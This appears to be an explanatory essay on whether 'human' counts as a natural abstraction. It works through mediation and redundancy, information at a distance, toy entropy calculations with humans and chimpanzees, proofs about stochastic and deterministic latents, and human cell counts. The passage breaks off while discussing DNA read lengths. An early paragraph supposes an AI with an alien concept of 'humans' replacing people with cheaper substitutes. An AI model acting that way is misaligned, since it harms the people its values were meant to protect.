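# Is "human" a natural abstraction? Testing the category for redundancy and for relevance at a distance

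## The question and the two criteria

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different kinds of mind would arrive at because of structure in the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that most everyday human concepts are of this kind. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), has worked on the hypothesis since about 2020, more recently with David Lorell. Their usual examples are temperature, chairs and dogs. "Human" is a less clear-cut example, and more depends on whether it is a natural abstraction. The question is whether a mind that models the world quite differently from the way people do, with other senses and other purposes, would still have a variable in its model that matches "human".

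The question matters in practice to alignment researchers because instructions and values often refer to humans, and an order not to hurt anyone protects only those the machine counts as someone. Wentworth wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that people care about trees, cars and other humans, and not directly about the quantum states underneath. A machine that is to share those values needs the same objects in its model. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he described what would happen if no faithful translation existed between human concepts and an AI's internal ones. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fit its own alien conception of "humans", and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources to maintain and that nobody would call human. Obeying instructions would also fail, because the words in them would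 have no counterpart inside the machine.

Wentworth took this to be roughly what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects, and gave it perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence for concepts tied to action, and the most for concepts whose boundary depends on the mind's own internals, such as "easy to understand". Another reply listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" among the concepts less likely to diverge, though a further commenter disputed "marriage". People learn "human" both as a biological kind, which is probably about as unlikely to diverge as "apple", and as "someone like me", which is more likely to diverge.

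The usual argument for something like the hypothesis comes from how people learn words. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell count 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into those that contain a dog and those that do not. A learner with no preconceptions would need something like 2^8,000,000 labelled images to find the right one, yet people usually grasp what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. They must therefore do nearly all the learning before they hear the word, by noticing patterns that other people also notice in different dogs.

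### Latent variables and bits

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain what people do observe. The bias of a bent coin is a latent variable because people see only heads and tails. The flips are the observables, the separate pieces of the world that a test covers. For "human", the observables might be the cells of a body, the traits of a person or whole groups of people.

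Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A fair six-sided die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Learning whether the die roll is even or odd leaves three equally likely results, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the roll and whether it is even is therefore 1 bit. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known.

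### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one mind can be sure that its own latent variable can be reconstructed from another mind's model. The theorems tolerate small errors and rest on two conditions.

Mediation requires that the observables be independent of one another once the latent variable is known. For example, if a die has an unknown bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence that the die is loaded. Knowing the exact bias screens off the earlier rolls, meaning that they no longer help predict the next one, because they were useful only as evidence about the bias. For two observables X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable Λ, the condition is P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

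Redundancy requires that each observable alone be enough to recover the latent variable. In symbols, H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i, or in practice at most a small error ε. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and any one patch is enough to tell the bicycle's colour. The opposite of redundancy is synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, seeing only one gives no information about whether they match, but seeing both is enough to tell.

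That is the strong form of redundancy. The weak form requires only that one can still recover the latent variable after leaving out any one observable. A single roll is not enough to determine a die's bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as the full set. With single rolls as the observables, the bias therefore satisfies the weak form but not the strong one. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the weak form as cleaner but notes that it gives looser numerical results.

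A latent variable that satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error, is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If we divide the gas into chunks that are large compared with a molecule and not too close together, measuring any one chunk gives the temperature of all of them, which is redundancy. Mediation also holds, because chaotic collisions have scrambled everything except the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk tell us nothing more about those in another. Temperature therefore summarises all the information the chunks share, and only that information.

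Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose the observables are three flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates, since the flips are independent given the bias, but no single flip reveals it. No other latent works either. Strong redundancy requires the first flip alone to determine the latent, and a flip has only two outcomes, so any latent that varies must be equivalent to the first flip. But the other two flips do not reveal the first, and knowing the first does not make them independent. Now suppose the observables are the first 500 and last 500 of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Each block is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points, and the blocks are independent given the bias. The larger observables therefore make the bias a natural latent.

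### Information at a distance

Wentworth's other criterion, which is older and which he put at the centre of the hypothesis in 2021, concerns information at a distance. This is the information about a system that remains after many intervening steps of space, time or causation. Most facts about a system make no difference far away from it. A gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth conjectures that little information remains at a distance, and that this is the information people have concepts for.

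He split the conjecture into three sub-claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, everything relevant far away can be summarised in far fewer dimensions than the system has. It could be tested by simulating something realistic in detail and checking whether the information that gets far is low-dimensional. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and speech. It could be tested in the same simulation by checking whether that information corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. It could be tested by training artificial learners in an environment whose abstractions are already clear and looking for those abstractions inside them.

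Human-compatibility looks like the harder criterion to judge for "human". Plenty of information from a person reaches other places, through body heat, carbon dioxide, votes and purchases. In each case, it is an open question whether the information that lasts picks out a "human" or only a "warm animal" or a "buyer".

"Far away" must also be defined. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Wentworth described nested shells around a system, each of which any influence must cross to reach the next. By his telephone theorem, only information that crosses the shells almost perfectly lasts in the long run. The shells can run in any direction, and the resulting abstraction can depend on the direction. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone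 inside. Wentworth agreed that observers along the two beams would get different abstractions of the house.

The answer also depends on the distance chosen. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long review of the programme in March 2023, pointed out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise for anyone in another galaxy. They objected that the theorems describe an infinite limit, while the concepts people care about apply at finite distances. A verdict under this criterion therefore has to name a distance. It usually has to name a query as well, meaning the question whose answer the category is supposed to help predict, because a gear's angle helps answer queries about the gearbox but not about rust.

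The two criteria overlap, because a signal that reaches many distant places is present in each of them, and so is redundant. But information can be redundant without being relevant at a distance. Nearly every cell of a human body holds a copy of the genome, so its sequence is extremely redundant, yet almost no information about that sequence reaches a stranger across the street.

### Two variables under one word

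"Human" can name two different latent variables, and the tests give different results for the two. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* draws the distinction using dogs. One variable is the answer to "is this a dog?", and its observables are the properties of a single animal. Face, fur, bark and genome are each enough to answer the question, and many of these properties become roughly independent once the answer is known. The other variable is the general statistics of dogs, and its observables are many individual dogs.

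Membership, the yes-or-no variable "is this individual human?", corresponds to the first and holds at most 1 bit. Its observables are the traits of one individual, such as a face, a voice or a stretch of DNA. Membership will mediate between these traits approximately at best, because people differ in ways that tie traits together. Sex, for example, links the pitch of a voice to the chromosomes.

The species profile is the general statistics of humans as a group, such as typical genome, anatomy and lifespan. It is enormous by comparison. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that for dogs, the consensus genome alone is about 1.2 gigabytes, and remark that people find it useful to think of dogs as sharing such a profile without knowing most of its contents. They also note that one dog is not enough to establish the profile, since that dog may have three legs. Likewise, one person may have lost a leg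 or lived to 104. As in the three-flip problem, the solution is a larger sample. If one observable is a thousand or ten thousand people chosen at random, and the next is as many others, each group gives nearly the same estimate of the profile. The groups should not split families between them, because relatives resemble one another beyond what the profile explains.

A reader of the essay objected that this is circular, because the profile of dogs depends on which animals count as dogs, which in turn depends on the profile. The reply was that ordinary clustering methods are circular in the same way and work well. They guess the members, compute the profile, reassign the members by the profile, and repeat until nothing changes. Two equations that define x in terms of y and y in terms of x are uninformative only if one is a rewriting of the other. Otherwise they usually have a small number of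 separate solutions. That seems right, but it does not answer the reader's further complaint that someone who knows to look at fur and genomes already knows a good deal about dogs. The reply to that was a concession that the choice of properties is a separate matter, along with the hope that any wide and typical selection would produce the same clusters.

### The choice of observables

A variable is natural only relative to a set of observables, and may not be natural over others. For example, when the gas in a piston can expand, heat up or leak, the natural latent over separate chunks of it is temperature, pressure and density together. If that piston pushes against a second one that holds a different gas at another temperature, the natural latent across the pair is pressure alone, because only pressure is equal on both sides. If the gas cools until it freezes, the natural latent becomes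 the position and orientation of the solid.

How much membership explains depends on which individuals are included. In a room that contains only people, the answer to "is this individual human?" never varies. The variable therefore has zero entropy, so it passes the redundancy test trivially and explains nothing. If we add chimpanzees, shop mannequins and a few voices on the telephone, the answer varies and the variable begins to explain something, though an observer who sees only silhouettes can't tell a mannequin from a person.

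Senses also restrict the choice of abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems with identical goals and freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first ends up with a concept of "blue", the obvious explanation is the difference in cameras. A defender of the hypothesis can accept that, but then the hypothesis covers only minds with access to the relevant observables.

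Chan, Lang and Jenner made a stronger version of the point. In their example, two particles are always either both to the left of some mark or both to the right. Their positions carry redundant information, because each reveals the other's side, but there is no redundancy if the particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which is an equally respectable description in physics. Wentworth answered that physical influence is local, and that this gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into pieces. One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical, since a physicist can very reasonably use a centre of mass. The disagreement may matter less for "human" than it does in general, because most observers would find cells, organs and persons to be pieces. But it still means that nobody can judge the category without first saying what the pieces are.

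### What anyone has tested

The complaint in the 2023 review that bears most on "human" was the lack of empirical evidence. Wentworth had always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but Chan, Lang and Jenner found no major test of it, almost two years after he announced a testing project and more than three years after the work began. They added that the theorems did not establish the central claim that the summaries are low-dimensional. Wentworth largely agreed on the second point and said he had once put the claim too strongly. On the first, he replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right theory quickly, without stopping to make each step defensible to outsiders.

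The work he and others have produced since is still mostly theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full-time, and most of the outputs it lists are mathematical. The main one from Wentworth and Lorell, the 2025 paper, contains proofs and a worked coin example but no new experiment. For evidence that minds converge, it relies on the fact that language works and on other people's studies of neural networks.

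The best known of those studies, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, proposed that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Other researchers have since argued over what exactly converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, whether or not the networks agree. After correcting for this, it finds little evidence of global agreement, in which whole maps of concepts would match. It still finds that two models tend to place the same items next to a given item. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models do not show the same agreement about how far apart those neighbours are. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues showed that the correction can itself erase global agreement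 when researchers apply it to the best score among many layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Even a clear result here would tell us little about "human". Two networks can place the same pictures next to a photograph of a nurse without having any single variable for membership, let alone one that satisfies mediation. The networks also have a great deal in common to begin with, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that similar learners under similar pressures will come to share concepts whether or not those concepts are features of the world at a distance. Its main example is image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs, until someone adds a barely visible pattern and the network reports a toaster where people see an apple. When Fort and colleagues required classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the attacks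 that still worked made sense to people too. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The shared concept therefore depended on a detail of the classifiers' design. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* (2026) makes the related argument that today's systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. One commenter on the convergence essay replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are close to universal. If so, the essay's distinction between concepts that similar learners share and features of the world matters much less, but nobody has settled that by experiment either.

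Wentworth's original goal was an instrument, which he compared to a thermometer, that someone could point at any environment to read off its abstractions. A researcher could point it at a busy street and see whether "human" was among them. No such instrument exists, and nobody has published a full formal test of the category. But biologists and physicians have gathered a large stock of data on cells, genomes, skeletons and drug responses for other purposes. The two criteria are definite enough to apply to those data by reasoning. This means fixing the observables, then asking whether each one reveals membership or the profile, what correlations remain, and what still matters at the distance in question. The resulting verdict is an inference from published findings, without a measured ε, and a proper test could overturn it.

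## What passing the test guarantees, with a worked example

Mediation and redundancy are worth testing for because of a theorem about two latent variables over the same observables. If one variable, Λ, satisfies mediation and the other, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′, meaning that anyone who knows the value of Λ can work out the value of Λ′. This holds even if the two variables come from the models of very different minds.

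In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe between two observables. If information can get from one to the other only through the pipe, anything present at both ends must have gone through it. In the exact case with two observables, redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

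A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also determines every variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it the largest of those. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling.

In a closed container of gas, temperature contains exactly what two chunks of the gas share. Temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll still mediates between the chunks, but the die roll is extra information. Either chunk reveals whether the gas is above 50 °C, but that fact leaves out the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, which they have not proved, that many kinds of mind would use variables that, like temperature, contain exactly what is shared. A mind that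 predicts one thing from another and has little room for storage would tend to keep the smallest mediator. A mind that has to cope when one of its inputs fails would tend to track whatever is redundant.

They also give an example that connects the theorem to information at a distance. In some systems, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while everything else gets scrambled. That part is then an approximate natural latent between the early and late states. A person's species lasts in this way over a lifetime, unlike what they had for breakfast.

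### What the other mind must have in common

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two minds, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. For this, Bob's model has to give the same probability as Alice's to every combination of the observables X₁ and X₂, and his latent variable has to mediate between them. Alice and Bob can disagree about anything else, such as whether people have souls, provided that they expect to see the same faces with the same genomes.

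Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. The "if" is the theorem above. The "only if" holds because X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, since once we know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it. Bob can therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. If he thinks of individuals purely as faces, he can recover "human" only if a face reveals membership, and the same goes for genomes. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob therefore requires redundancy.

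This result is strong, but its assumptions exclude a good deal. A reviewer of the earlier *Natural Latents: The Math* pointed out that both minds need nearly the same observables and the same beliefs about them, and that Wentworth and Lorell seem to have had trouble building useful applications. The reviewer also worried that a mind with a great deal of computing power might replace the concept of a tree with a complete list of kinds of tree. Such a mind would still have all the information, but it might not be easy to find.

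The same could happen with "human". A mind might sort individuals into thousands of finer types and never group the human ones together. Whether an individual is human would still be a function of its finer type, so the theorem would hold, but it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to latent variables. That work is a large part of the problem for anyone who wants an AI to protect humans.

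### Errors and how they add up

In the exact case, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty. This is a deterministic constraint, a rule linking the observables that never fails. An exact natural latent exists only if there is such a rule and the observables are independent once we know the value on which they agree. (A constant counts as a rule, but a natural latent that never varies is of no interest.)

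Few rules in biology never fail, so the useful version of the theorem allows for errors. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest value of H(Λ′ | Xᵢ), the average number of bits someone would still need to specify Λ′ after seeing one observable. With two observables, the mediation error, ε_med, is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information that remains between them once we know Λ. The theorem then becomes

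H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same one. After seeing the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first median averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof halves that bound.

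With the weak form of redundancy, the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat 1,000 die rolls as two blocks of 500.

*Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of a die rolled many times. The die's bias is approximately natural over the rolls, but their exact average frequencies are not, because someone who knows those frequencies and all but one of the rolls can deduce the missing one. Similarly, the exact average height of everyone alive is a poor latent variable, because together with the heights of all but one person it reveals the height of that person. The species profile therefore has to be somewhat blurred, as an estimate from a sample would be.

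### A toy test with humans and chimpanzees

Suppose an organism is equally likely to be a human or a chimpanzee, so its species has an entropy of 1 bit. We observe two traits, perhaps its face and a stretch of its DNA. Each indicates the species and is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. The numbers are invented, and a real stretch of DNA could be much more accurate.

The two traits agree 98% of the time and share about 0.86 bits. Once we know the species, they share nothing, because the mistakes are independent. The mediation error is therefore zero. The redundancy error is the entropy of a variable that goes one way 1% of the time:

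−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Membership is an approximate natural latent here, and no exact one exists. Every combination of readings sometimes occurs, so only a constant could satisfy redundancy exactly, and a constant fails mediation by all 0.86 bits that the traits share. By the theorem, any exact mediator other than membership determines membership to within about 0.16 bits. The chance of guessing a yes-or-no variable wrongly is at most half its remaining entropy in bits, so a mind with such a mediator could name the species correctly at least 92% of the time.

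Larger observables greatly reduce the redundancy error. If each observable is a group of three such traits, the error falls to about 0.0024 bits, and the other mind could name the species correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

Now suppose that 20% of the organisms are juveniles, in both species, and that each of the two original traits also reveals age without error. A face might do so, and the second trait could be a set of teeth. Knowing the species no longer makes the traits independent, because a young face still predicts milk teeth. The information they share, given the species, is the whole entropy of age:

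−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Species alone fails mediation by that amount, which is large for a variable that holds only 1 bit. Species and age together mediate exactly, and because each trait reveals age perfectly, the pair's redundancy error is still 0.08 bits. The approximate natural latent over these two traits is therefore the pair, which has four values, such as "juvenile chimpanzee".

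Membership still keeps its guarantee, because the theorem requires only that the variable to be recovered be redundant, and each trait still reveals membership as well as before. Any mind whose latent variable mediates between the two traits can still recover the species to within 0.16 bits. But membership is no longer a complete summary, since it leaves out all 0.72 bits of the information about age. If "human" fails on mediation, other minds will have the category along with something more. A failure of redundancy is more serious, because some minds could then explain everything they observe without the category.

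The repair also depends on which traits are in the test. If we add a DNA sequence that reveals the species but not the age, species and age together no longer satisfy strong redundancy, because the sequence leaves about 0.80 bits of the pair unknown. The pair still satisfies the weak form, because whichever trait we leave out, another reveals the age. Real organisms have many facts like age that link some traits but not others. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) sets out Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which instead approaches the choice of latent variables through compression.

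### When nearly everyone is human

An error of 0.08 bits is small for a variable with 1 bit of entropy, but uninformative for a variable with less than 0.08 bits. Suppose that 99.9% of the individuals are human and the rest are chimpanzees. Membership then has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. Someone who always guesses "human" without looking at anything has a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits, far lower than the 0.08 bits in the balanced case.

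Without the information about age, the two original traits are each still wrong 1% of the time here. Because humans far outnumber chimpanzees, the individual is human in 91% of the cases where a trait indicates "chimpanzee". The redundancy error falls to about 0.005 bits, a sixteenth of what it was, but rises from 8% to 44% of the entropy of membership. The theorem now leaves about 0.010 of the 0.011 bits undetermined, so it guarantees almost nothing.

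A mind in this hospital would also have little reason to form the concept. A model that ignores species misses the 0.86 bits that the traits share in the balanced population, but only about 0.002 bits in the hospital. Errors therefore have to be compared with the variable's entropy.

### A measure for particular queries

Passing the test would show that membership summarises what the observables share. It would not show that membership helps with any particular query. The 2025 paper has no measure for that, but standard quantities from information theory are enough to build one. Let Q be the answer to the query, H be membership, and D be some set of detailed facts about the individual, such as age, weight or the activity of a liver enzyme. (H followed by brackets still means entropy.) The measure has three parts:

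- I(Q;H) is the number of bits that membership alone gives about the answer.
- I(Q;D|H) is the number of bits that the detailed facts add for someone who already knows membership.
- I(Q;H|D) is the number of bits that membership adds for someone who already knows the detailed facts.

If the second quantity is zero, membership screens off the details, meaning they add no information about the query once membership is known. If the third is zero, a mind that has the details can answer the query just as well without knowing who is human.

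The example uses the balanced population of humans and chimpanzees, a fifth of them juveniles. Let D be age. Suppose that every human and no chimpanzee has 46 chromosomes, that every adult and no juvenile has a full set of adult teeth, and that only adult chimpanzees have long canines.

| Query | Membership alone, I(Q;H) | Age, once membership is known, I(Q;D\|H) | Membership, once age is known, I(Q;H\|D) |
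|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have 46 chromosomes? | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Does it have all its adult teeth? | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Does it have long canines? | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

You learn more from membership about whether an individual has long canines if you already know its age. Without the age, membership provides 0.61 bits of information. For adults, who make up 80% of the population, it fully determines whether the canines are long. Knowing detailed facts about an individual can therefore make a category more useful as well as less.

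The result depends on what D contains. If we add an X-ray of the jaw to the age, the third quantity for long canines drops to zero, because the X-ray shows the teeth. If D includes a complete genome, the third quantity drops to zero for every query, because the genome identifies the species. Species may still be relevant to the query in that case, but D already includes it. The test is informative when D consists of facts that a different mind might plausibly track for its own reasons and that do not already identify the species.

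These quantities are also averages over a population, and they don't measure how harmful a mistake would be. In the hospital where 99.9% of patients are human, I(Q;H) can't exceed 0.011 bits, however badly a chimpanzee might react to a human dose.

### Graded and sharp versions of a category

So far, redundancy has meant that each observable almost determines the latent variable. *Natural Latents: The Math* used a looser definition, in which the observables only have to give the same information about the latent variable. For two observables, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) both have to be small, so once we have seen one observable, the other tells us little more about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that mediates between the observables a stochastic natural latent if it meets this looser condition, and a deterministic natural latent if it meets the stricter one.

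A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Suppose the temperature determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goosebumps, and both change at about the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from checking for goosebumps, but still does not know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is coarser and specifies only whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up.

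The looser definition also allows a latent to include irrelevant noise. For example, a coin's bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033 passes just as well as the bias alone. Two stochastic natural latents are therefore guaranteed to match only in what they reveal about the observables, while two deterministic ones carry nearly the same information overall.

For "human", a stochastic natural latent might be a degree of human-likeness, with every trait giving the same rough indication of it. A deterministic one would be a sharp category, possibly with more than two values. If a good graded variable always implied a sharp one that was nearly as good, anyone who found the graded variable would know that the sharp one existed.

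Wentworth and Lorell conjectured this and offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025. That August they announced their own proof. It relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to show that if you replace a latent variable with a random guess at it based on one observable, the replacement is nearly as redundant as the original. The lemma's proof shrank all the errors towards zero and used an approximation that is accurate for small differences between probabilities. But some of the probabilities shrank at the same rate, so the differences stayed as large relative to them as before.

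Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof to improve its bound. Their counterexample made the error grow more than tenfold, and further work with Lorell produced cases in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. They could not repair the step and withdrew the proof. The 2025 paper did not depend on that proof, because its theorems assume the stricter kind of redundancy.

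The conjecture itself still looked true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for cases where the best sharp variable does much worse than the best graded one. In their search over observables that take two values, the sharp variable's total error was at most about 1.82 times the graded one's, and a search with three values found no larger ratio. They did not manage to prove the conjecture, but wrote that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

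It took about seven months. In August 2026, after roughly a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent variable Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)].

The constant C is the same for every case. In Lorell's proof it was 1771. Other people, also working with AI models, lowered it to 698 and then to 96, the lowest proved value reported so far. C cannot be lower than about 1.95. A version for more than two observables has a bound that depends on how many there are.

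The size of the constant matters for a category as small as membership. A latent variable that never varies has a total error of only 0.86 bits, so an upper bound above that is useless. In the toy test without juveniles, the graded errors for membership add up to about 0.12 bits, and multiplying by 96 gives more than 11 bits. With groups of three traits, the graded errors add up to about 0.005 bits. Multiplying by 1771 gives 8.5 bits, which is still too high, but multiplying by 96 gives 0.46 bits, which is a weak but real guarantee.

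A sharp category can have far less error than the guarantee allows. If we use the first trait as the latent variable, so that anything with a human face counts as human, the total error in the toy test is about 0.14 bits, only 1.2 times the graded figure. Harwood and Gillen call this kind of variable a copy latent.

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. A stricter version, in which the sharp variable must also mediate at least as well as the graded one, is false. Suppose a latent variable copies the first trait one time in a thousand, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is about 0.00014 bits, and it mediates very slightly better than a constant. For these two traits, any sharp variable that mediates better than a constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.14 bits, a thousand times as much. A graded category can therefore capture a little of what the traits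 share with very little redundancy error, while a sharp one may need a much larger error to capture any of it.

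## The parts of one body

In a simple first case, the observables are the parts of a single body, and the latent variable is membership, meaning whether the whole body is human. As in the toy test, suppose the body is equally likely to be a human's or a chimpanzee's. An observer who knows both species well receives one part and can measure anything in it.

A single organ is enough to identify a body as human. A liver, for example, contains billions of cells, each with a full genome, and one genome would be sufficient. An observer who could only look at the liver might do much worse, but redundancy depends on the information the part contains, and other minds may have other instruments for reading it.

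Mediation fails, however, because a liver and a kidney from the same person have the same genome, and so still have much in common once we know that both are human. Two people differ at roughly one base (one letter of DNA) in a thousand, or about three million places in a genome of three billion bases. The organs therefore share something like millions of bits beyond the 1 bit in membership. The natural latent over the organs of one body is closer to "this individual", and membership is a small part of the information it contains. By the theorem, any mind that accounts for what the organs share can work out that they are human, even if it groups them only by person.

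### Cells

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70 kg man has about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria. Red blood cells make up 84% of the human cells. They have no nucleus, and neither do platelets, so only about 3 trillion human cells have one. The claim that bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one came from a rough calculation in the 1970s, which assumed that the whole gut was as full of bacteria as the colon. That ratio is about right only if red blood cells and platelets are left out of the count.

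Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, later surveyed about 400 cell types in 60 tissues and estimated about 36 trillion human cells for a man of the same weight, 28 trillion for a 60 kg woman and 17 trillion for a ten-year-old child. The biggest change was in cells with a nucleus, which rose to about 7 trillion, nearly half of them white blood cells. The 7 trillion figure is uncertain, because Sender, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells*, found only 1.8 trillion immune cells, which would lower it to between 5 and 6 trillion.

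| | Sender and colleagues, 2016 | Hatton and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells without a nucleus | 26 trillion | 29 trillion |
| Human cells with a nucleus | 3 trillion | 7 trillion |
| Bacteria | 38 trillion | 38 trillion (the 2016 figure) |
| Chance that a random cell has a human nucleus | about 4% | about 9% |

A cell picked at random from a person's body is a bacterium more than half the time. It has none of the person's DNA, and its strain is at most weak evidence of what kind of animal it lived in. Most of the other cells are red blood cells.

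A red cell can still be identified as human by its sugars and proteins. Chimpanzees and most other mammals make a sugar called Neu5Gc, which humans can't make because their copy of the necessary gene is broken. A red cell with almost no Neu5Gc on its surface is therefore human if the only alternative is a chimpanzee. Ferrets don't make the sugar either, but their haemoglobin, the protein that fills red cells, differs from the human kind. Haemoglobin alone would not be enough, because its main adult form has the same sequence in humans and chimpanzees. Platelets are easier to identify because they contain mitochondria, which have their own small genome.

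Membership therefore fails strong redundancy over single cells, mainly because of the bacteria. It easily satisfies weak redundancy, since we could remove any one cell, or a trillion of them, and still have plenty of human genomes left. But with tens of trillions of observables, weak redundancy gives only a very loose guarantee.

Larger observables help here, as they did with the coin flips. In a random sample of 100 cells, the chance that none has a human nucleus is about 1 in 100 on the 2016 count and about 1 in 20,000 on the 2023 count. Real tissue is not randomly mixed, so blocks of a cubic millimetre may be better. A cubic millimetre of blood contains about five million red cells, but normally also several thousand white cells, each with a nucleus. Most solid tissue also has many nuclei, though tooth enamel has none.

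The result also depends on whether we count the body's cells or weigh them. Most of the cells are bacteria and red blood cells, but the bacteria weigh about 0.2 kg in total, and 75% of the cell mass is in fat and muscle cells, which have nuclei but make up only about 0.2% of human cells by number. An observer who samples equal weights of tissue will therefore find human DNA in almost every sample.

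### How long a piece of DNA has to be

Many sequencing machines read DNA in pieces of about 150 bases. One such piece may or may not be enough to tell a human from a chimpanzee. The first detailed comparison of the two genomes, *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome* (2005), found that single bases differ at an average of 1.23% of positions. At 1.2%, a 150-base piece has 150 × 0.012 = 1.8 expected differences. If differences fall independently, the chance of none at all is

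0.988^150 ≈ 0.16.

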